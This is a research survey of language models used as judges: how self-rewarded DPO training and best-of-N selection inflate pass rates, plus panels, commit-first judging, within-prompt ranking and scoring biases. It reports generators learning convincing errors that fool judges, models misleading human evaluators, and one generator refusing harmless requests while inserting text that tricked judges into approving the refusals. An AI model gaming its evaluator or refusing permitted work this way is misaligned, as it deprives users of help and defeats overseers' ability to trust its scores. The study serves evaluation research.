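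The danger is greatest on hard prompts. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 5% of the time, 66% are wrong. If all 16 candidates in a pool are wrong, the judge accepts at least one 81% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in solutions to mathematics problems. They sorted problems by how many attempts the generator needed before a verifier accepted one, and asked human experts to recheck the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Needing more attempts is a sign that the problem is too hard for the generator, though the extra attempts don't themselves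 make a solution worse. Two language models also rechecked the solutions but were more lenient, rejecting only 24% and 13% of the last group.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) concludes that repeated sampling cannot bring weaker models to top performance if the verifier accepts wrong answers, even when the verifier is a set of human-written unit tests. Human judges can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, correctness increased, but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

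The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) finds that language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. There are exceptions, such as a mathematical reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### How far a pass rate can exceed accuracy

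Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, sets out the critics' case in most detail, starting from some simple accounting. Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each answer. Let a be the generator's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (the false-positive rate) and m the share of correct answers that it rejects (the false-negative rate). The judge's pass rate is then

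p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

and subtracting a from both sides gives the overstatement, the amount by which the pass rate exceeds accuracy:

p − a = (1 − a)f − a·m

In Zhou's main experiment, the generator initially answered 20.9% of questions correctly, and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones. At these rates, 209 of every 1,000 answers are correct and 791 are wrong. The judge accepts about 515 of the wrong answers and rejects about 8 of the correct ones, so it accepts about 716 in total. Its acceptance rate of 71.6% therefore overstates the generator's accuracy by 50.7 percentage points.

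Since f cannot exceed 1 and m cannot be negative, the overstatement is at most 1 − a, which is 5 percentage points for a generator with 95% accuracy and 80 for one with 20% accuracy. If accuracy and pass rate come from the same answers, no result could break this bound, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls the bound falsifiable. Experiments can show how close training comes to it.

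### Training on a model's own verdicts

For the training experiment, Zhou used Qwen3-4B as both generator and judge on GSM8K. Zhou switched off the generator's reasoning mode and required replies in a fixed format with a final answer and a short explanation. This kept the generator's accuracy low, so it could make many convincing errors.

In each of two rounds, the generator produced four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge received the question, the answer and the explanation, but no reference solution, and gave a score between 0 and 1. Zhou treated answers scoring 0.5 or more as accepted, paired them with rejected answers to the same question, and trained the generator on the pairs with DPO. As an outside check, a program compared final answers to 1,319 test questions with the known solutions, which the judge never received.

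Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model was answering nearly all the questions correctly. In longer, five-round runs on 128 of the test questions, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not change significantly.

The judge might have become more lenient during training, since it was the same model as the generator. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the new answers. That judge's false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89% on the 128-question subset, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. In the same test, the rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter version. So the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. Those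 the judge accepted were cleanly structured but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were also shorter on average than before, so a preference for length cannot explain the result.

A control experiment kept the algorithm and data the same but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the overstatement changed by less than 1 point. In the matching runs with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The control shows that DPO alone does not cause the overstatement to grow. Even a perfect reward added only 3 points of accuracy, so there was little to gain in this setup, and the rise in convincing errors is therefore stronger evidence against the judge than the lack of improvement.

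These results complicate the argument from the generation-verification gap. Before training, 28% of the answers that the judge accepted were correct, compared with 21% of all answers, so its verdicts contained useful information, although part of this difference may come from easy questions. After training, in the run for which Zhou gives full figures, about 21% of accepted answers were correct, nearly the same as the generator's overall accuracy. Song and colleagues' guarantee holds only if training reproduces the distribution of accepted answers. DPO instead increased whatever distinguished accepted answers from rejected ones, which in this experiment was mostly their appearance.

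### Best-of-16 without training

Selection can produce a similar overstatement without any training. Zhou took 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each, this time with reasoning switched on. The same model judged the programs without running them, and hidden unit tests measured whether they worked. If the judge accepted several candidates, the system picked one at random.

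| | One candidate | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate for the selected program | about 47% | about 88% |
| Selected programs that pass the unit tests | 27% | 29% |
| Overstatement | 20 points | 58.8 points |

The small gain in true quality is more informative than the rise in the judge's pass rate, which is bound to happen as N grows. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, point out that if a system keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer, its accuracy approaches the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. With a yes-or-no judge, sampling more candidates after the first acceptance doesn't improve accuracy.

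This precision must be high on each problem separately. Zhou's figures for single programs imply that about 46% of those the judge accepted were correct, far more than the 29% that best-of-16 achieved. The two calculations treat unusable outputs slightly differently, but most of the difference probably comes from hard problems. A filter can discard every answer to a problem that the generator can't solve, whereas best-of-N must return one. When all 16 programs are wrong, best-of-16 returns one that looks right, if there is one.

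The overstatement still averaged 54.7 points when Zhou regenerated the pool with other random seeds. It fell to 37.8 points when Qwen3-8B judged the original programs.

The wording of the judge's prompt made a large difference for some models. On the same programs and test results, Llama-3.1-8B understated the success of the selected programs by 10.6 points with a strict prompt and overstated it by 72.2 points with a lenient one. Zhou also found an overstatement of 34.8 points on 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but this result is less reliable because the generator gave no readable final answer in almost a third of its attempts.

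### Why a strict panel accepts the same errors

To test whether different judges would catch each other's mistakes, Zhou had models from three families grade the answers from the GSM8K experiment and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the generator's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
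| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| All three, if their errors were independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

These figures come from the run with the least inflation. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. Although the generator had trained only on its own verdicts, its errors also became more convincing to Llama and Gemma.

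The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. Requiring three approvals helps when the judges reject different answers, but after training Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything, and Llama also rejected most of the answers they rejected. The last row of the table shows that correlated errors are only part of the explanation. With acceptance rates this high, even three independent judges would have approved 47% of the wrong answers. Correlation added 20 points to the panel's false-positive rate before training and 8 points afterwards.

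Using the panel in training made the problem worse. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, accuracy did not change, but the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Zhou argues that no ordinary voting rule can solve this problem. Let s measure how plausible a wrong answer looks, and suppose judge i accepts it with probability qᵢ(s), which never decreases as s rises. Given s, the judges decide independently. A voting rule is monotone if changing one vote from "reject" to "accept" never turns the panel's verdict from acceptance to rejection. Majority voting and unanimity are monotone.

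We can model each judge as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and accepting if qᵢ(s) is at least that number. If the random numbers stay fixed, raising s can only change votes from "reject" to "accept", so under a monotone rule it never makes the panel less likely to accept. When every qᵢ(s) is close to 1, any rule that accepts when all judges accept will almost always accept the answer. For example, a panel of three that requires unanimity accepts 34% of answers if each judge independently accepts with probability 0.7, and 97% if each accepts with probability 0.99.

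The proof is valid, but its conclusion is close to its premise. If every judge approves a wrong answer, no sensible vote will reject it. How much this matters in practice depends on how many wrong answers the generator can get past every judge. Even after training, Llama rejected 43% of the wrong answers, so at least that share failed to convince every judge.

The assumption of a single plausibility signal is also too simple. It implies that judges differ only in strictness, apart from chance, but they may respond to different flaws, and an answer that hides one flaw may still reveal another. The correlations between Zhou's judges on wrong answers ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, which fits a common signal but leaves much of their behaviour unexplained. The theorem also covers only wrong answers, so a panel could still choose well if correct answers looked more plausible than wrong ones. Zhou's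 panels did help before any optimisation. In the programming experiment, a panel of three accepted 16% of wrong programs, compared with 26% for its best member.

Judges can also share errors for reasons other than plausibility. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) altered numbers or names in true statements and asked small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models whether the results were factual. All three models accepted the same false statement more often than they would have if their errors were independent, 3 times as often for altered numbers and 18 times as often for altered names. When given a trusted reference text, they never all accepted a false statement. The shared errors could come from the models responding to the same signs of plausibility, but the models may also have lacked the same facts.

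Choosing a judge from another model family still has some value. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that models improved accuracy more when they judged answers from other families than when they judged their own. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their relatives. Zhou's experiments partly support using a judge from another family. On the same test questions, the overstatement was 40 points when Qwen trained on Llama's verdicts and 61 points when it trained on its own.

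### A judge that answers first

As a remedy, Zhou proposes that the judge solve the problem and write down its own answer before it may use the candidate's, then accept the candidate only if the two answers match. The idea builds on earlier work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 misjudged answers to mathematics problems it could solve on its own, because the answers it was shown misled it. In the paper's test, GPT-4 approved incorrect answers in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the same prompt asked it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it generated its solution separately and was then shown that solution as a reference.

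Zhou tested several versions of the judge on the convincing errors from the GSM8K experiment. On the 128-question subset, the ordinary judge accepted 89% of wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain reduced this only to 71.9%. Requiring it to commit to its own answer before comparing reduced it to 1.2%, even though the candidate was still visible in the prompt. On the full test set, a judge that couldn't see the candidate until it had finished its own answer accepted 1.2% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

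A judge that works independently can match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when it answered as a judge, which gives a limit of 7%. Its false-positive rate under the recompute prompt was 71.9%, about ten times that limit. If the model did recompute the answers as instructed, the candidate answers must have influenced its calculations, an effect known as anchoring.

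Zhou attributes the improvement to commitment, but extra room to reason may also have helped. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text, often single words). In later experiments with Gemma, the judge that solved problems blind had a limit of 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode was on. Comparing the judges with equal token budgets would separate the two effects.

The remedy also worked as a training reward. Over two rounds and three runs, a judge that solved each problem blind accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat.

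In this successful case, the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, while the generator, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. A developer with such a judge would do better to return the judge's answers than to select among the generator's. In effect, the judge checks each candidate against its own answer, so its verdicts are only as reliable as those answers.

In the programming experiment, Zhou applied the commit-first rule to the same pool of 16 programs per problem, using judges of different sizes. The rule reduced the overstatement from 37.8 to 22.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 for the 1.7-billion one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong and so made a poor key. The result for a 14-billion judge was about the same as for the 8-billion one, at 22.5 points.

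In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) ran a similar test with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the best two from each round served as starting points for the next. Half of a program's score came from visible unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged it using DeepEval, a popular evaluation package, with the recommended settings. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

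One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests. The typical error was to merge intervals such as (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The judge's explanation correctly described the effect of the faulty line and cited it as a reason for full marks. With the commit-first rule, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs.

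The rule backfired on a second task, reading durations from text. The number of high-scoring but incorrect programs rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. In one run, the programs ended with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution.

Gozel suggests checking in advance whether the judge can solve the tasks. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and when it served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the run's 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. A judge's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe for a given task. Commit-first judging also seems to have succeeded on the interval task partly by luck, since Opus could easily have committed to a wrong solution.

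Gozel's study covers only four short programming tasks, two of which showed no problem under any judge. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The study's survey of existing software is still useful. Of 24 default judge configurations in popular packages, none used the commit-first rule, and nine included instructions to work through the problem with the candidate already in view.

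The need to match answers is a further restriction. Integers are easy to compare, but two correct programs or two good essays may have almost nothing in common. Zhou proposes that judges of open-ended work could commit to grading criteria or runnable tests instead, but leaves this for future research.

### Where the effect is large and where it is small

Zhou's training experiments produced large overstatements in Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that could not reason before answering. The overstatements were much smaller for accurate generators.

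| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Highest possible overstatement | Overstatement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, harder variants of GSM8K, free reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

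The overstatement was smaller when the generators could reason freely, between 8.6 and 12.5 points, mainly because they made fewer mistakes. The judge in the third row still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, though. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the judge was slightly too strict. A difficult benchmark does not guarantee a large overstatement either. Qwen3-4B solved 63.7% of the hardest MATH problems with free reasoning, and before any training its judge overstated that score by only 8.6 points.

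Zhou repeated the GSM8K experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as generator and judge. Accuracy was low, yet inflation grew in only three runs. In those three, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed near 24%, and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor that share rose. All five runs used the same settings, so chance determined whether training made the errors more convincing. However, the judge was already unreliable before training, when its pass rate overstated accuracy by 41 points.

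The judge's initial strictness also matters. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, and its pass rate rose less. This difference in strictness helps reconcile Zhou's results with the successes of Simonds and colleagues, whose judge accepted around 10% of wrong answers to integration problems, compared with 65% in Zhou's main experiment. Multiplying the judge's initial false-positive rate by the generator's error rate gives a rough idea of how vulnerable a loop is, and Zhou found that this product correctly ranked the settings by severity. Measuring it requires some questions with known answers.

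For open-ended tasks, the best evidence comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained small judges to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to reward generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used gpt-oss-120b's own scores as a proxy for true quality. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, most generators eventually reached the maximum training score of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although the larger judges delayed the decline. It happened even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, which had agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers before it was used to train generators.

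Judges that reasoned before scoring could still be misled, even though the larger model's scores kept rising too and the problem seemed solved. The researchers read the answers of the best-scoring generator, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it was refusing harmless requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

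## Whether a judge can pick the best of several answers to the same prompt

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings of answers to many prompts. A judge can do well on this check just by telling easy prompts from hard ones, but best-of-N depends entirely on ranking answers to the same prompt.

### Overall and within-prompt agreement

Landesberg separates the two abilities by splitting each number into an average for the prompt and a deviation from that average. For answer i to prompt x, with judge score S and true quality Q,

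S(x, i) = average S for prompt x + s(x, i)

Q(x, i) = average Q for prompt x + q(x, i)

Adding the same amount to every score in a pool leaves the winner unchanged, so only the deviations s and q matter for selection. Their correlation is the within-prompt correlation. The overall correlation also includes the agreement between the prompt averages. If b_S and b_Q are the shares of the variance in S and Q that lie between prompts, then

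r_overall = √(b_S·b_Q) · r_between + √((1 − b_S)(1 − b_Q)) · r_within

In Landesberg's main dataset, the correlation between judge scores and quality was 0.47 overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in judge scores and 81% of the variance in quality, so the between-prompt correlation has a weight of 0.77 in the overall figure and the within-prompt correlation has a weight of 0.22. Ranking answers to the same prompt therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. With the same agreement on prompt averages, a judge that ranked each prompt's answers at random would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that ranked them perfectly would reach only 0.63.

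A more direct measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that a judge captures:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Here Q_judge is the average quality of the answers the judge picks, Q_random is the average under random choice, and Q_best is the average under perfect selection. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice averages 0.74. A judge that scores all four equally has a recovery of zero, and one that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of −27%, because that answer is below the average.

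### Landesberg's measurements

Each of the 5,000 prompts in the main test had four answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The judge, which gave scores without reasons, picked the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. Its recovery was 21.0%. About 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. When the scores differed, the better answer had the higher score 67.6% of the time.

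Each prompt also had a fifth, deliberately bad answer. Including it raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. Recovery is therefore meaningful only when measured on answers like those the system will choose between.

Landesberg repeated the test with five named judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
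|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The normal model predicts that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. As in the main test, this prediction is accurate to within about six percentage points for all five judges. The within-prompt correlation, unlike the overall correlation, is therefore a useful guide to how much selection will gain.

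The reference labels that stand in for true quality are probably not human ratings. Landesberg takes them from an earlier project without explaining how they were produced. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) appear to describe that project in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which uses 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers. Their reference labels are scores from GPT-5, and their judge is the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. Landesberg, however, names the same version of GPT-5 as the judge in the main test. If the labels are the same, either GPT-5 agreed poorly with its own earlier scores or the main results actually came from GPT-4.1-nano. Some details favour the second explanation. Landesberg reports running GPT-5 at temperature 0, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan found unavailable for that model, and GPT-5 had a recovery of 79.8% in a separate test on 40 prompts.

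The 21.0% figure therefore probably measures how well one model's scores predict another's, and it may understate what a strong judge can do. GPT-5.2 may lead the table partly because it is closely related to the model that produced the labels. Problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. On 512 mathematics problems, Landesberg measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%, so the labels alone don't explain the weak selection.

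### Ties and the choice of scale

Landesberg attributes much of the gap between predicted recovery (27%) and measured recovery (21%) to tied scores. In a simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, but rounding to five levels reduced it to 40.8%. Real judges do worse than the simulation suggests because their scores cluster on a few values.

A coarse scoring scale can make even a very strong judge much worse at picking a correct answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had current models grade 16 answers to each problem. In an early run on a scale from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 of the 16 answers shared the top score on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 picked a correct answer 67.3% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 100, two to four answers shared the top score, and Opus's accuracy rose to about 91%.

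A finer scale helps only if the judge has a preference that the coarser scale does not record. When Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, replaced true-or-false verdicts on each grading criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. This reduced ties in all eight settings, but the ratings were not consistently more accurate than the verdicts. With the stronger of the two judges, a generator trained on the ratings still did better than one trained on the verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, probably because it could learn from more of the pools.

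### Direct comparison of answers

In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs, direct comparison removed most ties and raised recovery from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2%. On pairs where the separate scores had tied but the labels favoured one answer, the direct verdicts were right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the two answers were close in quality to 94.1% when they were far apart.

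These results don't justify expecting the same improvement in best-of-4. With two candidates, both recovery figures equal 2a − 1, where a is the share of correct choices and a tie counts as half. This formula counts all mistakes equally, whereas the 21.0% in the main test weights each mistake by the quality it loses, so the near-identical 21.0% and 21.1% measure different things. The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer. If both methods got all of these right, their recoveries on the remaining pairs were about 15% and 58%. If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano, part of the improvement comes from using a stronger judge.

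When Landesberg tried direct comparison on pools of four, it did worse than separate scoring:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the six calls cover each pair in only one order, so a preference for the first or second position could have distorted the results. A larger dataset gave the opposite result, with a recovery of 51.3% for comparisons and 20.7% for scores, but almost none of its prompts had all six comparisons.

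Picking the best answer from a pool is harder than judging a single pair because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to pick out a verified piece of work from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with just one. Accuracy dropped most when the judges had to compare long records of the agents' steps.

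### The JETTS benchmark

JETTS, a benchmark from Salesforce, directly tests how well judges choose the best of several answers to the same prompt. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten judges choose among answers from eight generators on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each pool held ten answers from the same generator, nine sampled randomly and one produced by greedy decoding. Judges compared all pairs or rated each answer from 1 to 5, depending on which method they supported. In two other tasks, they guided unfinished answers and wrote feedback for revisions.

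The benchmark measures improvement over the greedy answer, which a developer can have without any judge:

h = (Q_judge − Q_greedy) / (Q_best − Q_greedy)

Random choice scores −0.193 because random samples are on average worse than the greedy answer. A judge can therefore beat random choice and still choose worse answers than greedy decoding does on average. The last column below converts the averages into approximate recovery, for comparison with Landesberg's results.

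| Selector | h | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 24% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| Greedy answer, no judge | 0 | 16% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Random choice | −0.193 | 0% |

Two of the 70-billion-parameter judges beat the best reward model, but four of the ten judges did worse than greedy decoding. On mathematics, no judge reliably beat choosing the most common answer, and judges about a tenth of the generator's size usually lowered accuracy. On programming, judges of every size made results worse on average. Judges helped most with instruction following, but only on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo graded the results, and not on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions. Some of the apparent gain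 on AlpacaEval may therefore come from preferences the judges share with GPT-4 Turbo.

Comparing answers in pairs worked better than rating each one separately on every dataset except one, a programming set where both methods did harm. When rating separately, the judges were too lenient. They gave many answers 4 or 5 out of 5, and the most lenient judges gave all ten answers the same high score. The result could then be very poor or nearly perfect, depending on how ties were broken.

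Zhou and colleagues also show how an easier test can hide a judge's weakness. The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic are only four percentage points apart on RewardBench, a popular benchmark for judges, but the larger one's h was more than four times as high. RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so a judge can often identify the better one from its style. Ten answers from one generator offer fewer such clues. Landesberg's pilot with four fresh answers from a single model fits this explanation. The overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%, a very uncertain figure because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

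### Order, length and style

A judge's bias changes the winner only if it favours some answers in the pool over others. Harshness towards every answer has no effect, but a preference for the first position, for long answers or for bullet points can decide a close contest. (A judge may also favour its own writing, which matters most when rounds repeat.)

A simple way to measure order bias is to swap two answers and count how often the verdict flips. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is correct, Subramanian found that the small Qwen3.5-4B flipped 43.1% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 flipped 29.3%. GPT-5.6 flipped 9.7% without reasoning and 1.4% with it, and Opus 5.5 with reasoning flipped 2.6%. Order bias is therefore a minor problem for the strongest judges now, at least on questions with a correct answer.

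Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant bias toward one position, but it doesn't produce a winner when the judge has no consistent preference between the answers. If the system discards contradictory verdicts, a judge like Haiku would leave more than a quarter of such pairs undecided. Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

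Researchers can measure length and style bias by rewriting an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Microsoft and Yonsei University, recasting answers as comprehensive lists reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases, and changing their length did so in 36.6%. Newer models also favor elaborate answers. On RM-Bench, another benchmark of answer pairs, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one. For Haiku 5.5, the difference was 19.2 points.

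Such tests may use larger differences in style than an ordinary pool contains. When Subramanian had judges score 16 answers to the same problem, the correlation between score and length was between −0.02 and 0.06. Landesberg also found no systematic link between length and the judge's errors. So length bias may have little effect on selection from an ordinary pool until training lengthens the answers.

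One remedy is to compare only answers of similar length, as SERL does in training. Another is to adjust the scores, though adjustments that only rescale them cannot change the winner. Landesberg and Narayan learn a formula that predicts reference labels from judge scores and answer length. When Landesberg applied it to the five judges, recovery rose by 2.6 percentage points on average, but agreement with the labels on untied pairs fell by 3.7. Landesberg attributes this to length breaking many ties without reliably favouring the better answer.

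Judges can also mistake good presentation for good reasoning. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 judge-guided revisions. Some judges gave high marks to wrong answers because they were easy to follow, while others criticised small stylistic flaws in correct answers. As a result, the generator sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Leniency with long rule sets

Adding criteria to a judge's prompt can make it more lenient, although developers often add them to make it more careful. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a project at Princeton, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judges whether an answer broke a given rule, then asked about the same answer with that rule inside a larger set. An answer that breaks one rule also violates any set that contains it, but the judges often found a violation when they checked the rule alone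 and none when they checked the whole set.

In one case, an assistant told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending that they see a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice. When Haiku was given the same rule as one of 57 from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, it found no major violations. GPT-OSS-120B made a similar error about an answer that told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from someone drunker.

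The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and it almost always made the judge more lenient. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning did not reliably fix it, but training the judge and writing clearer rules both helped.

In best-of-N, this leniency could let an answer that breaks a rule tie with one that does not. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this. Checking all criteria in one call, instead of one call per criterion, increased ties within a pool in seven of eight settings. With a single call, a judge with 3 billion parameters approved criteria more often at every position in the list, especially in the early and middle parts, while the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS changed much less. Separate calls are safer, but a pool of 16 answers and ten criteria needs 160 of them.

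### What separates the tasks where judges select well

Judges select best when they can compare each answer with something definite, whether they work it out themselves or are given it. Subramanian (November 2026) tested current models as judges on the best-of-4 questions of RewardBench 2 and on 180 problems with a single correct answer and 16 candidates each. A third test compared the models' scores for 300 answers with human ratings of helpfulness.

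| Judge | RewardBench 2, best of 4 | Single-answer problems, best of 16 | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | 75.7% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 82.7% | 74.4% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 87.8% | 91.2% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 88.5% | 94.6% | 0.43 |

Every pool of 16 contained both correct and incorrect answers, and a random choice would be correct about 47.5% of the time on average. Measured against that baseline, recovery was roughly 51% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 83% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 90% for Opus. These recoveries are far higher than those on JETTS, whose judges were older and had at most 70 billion parameters. Reasoning can also matter more than size. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning was right on 84.0% of JudgeBench pairs, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

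A reference answer can replace most of this reasoning. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", inexpensive models that return probabilities without writing text. They picked a correct candidate 87.2% to 92.8% of the time when GPT-5.6 first wrote one short answer to each problem and they only had to check whether a candidate agreed with it. Without the reference, the best of them reached 79.3%. As with commit-first judging, the accuracy of a verdict based on a reference is limited by the accuracy of the reference.

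Giving a judge a reference answer can make it less accurate when a prompt has several good answers. On RewardBench 2, a reference lowered the accuracy of the strongest decision model from 87.0% to 81.8%, probably because the model penalised good answers that differed from the reference.

Better judges are harder to identify on open-ended tasks. All four judges in the table agreed about equally well with human ratings of helpfulness, and reasoning did not change GPT-5.6's agreement. Agreement was measured as an overall correlation, and the judges used a scale from 1 to 6, so the results could hide differences in how well they rank answers to the same prompt. Still, the results don't show that the large gains on single-answer problems carry over to preference tasks. In Landesberg's test on 300 chat prompts, asking the judge to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%.

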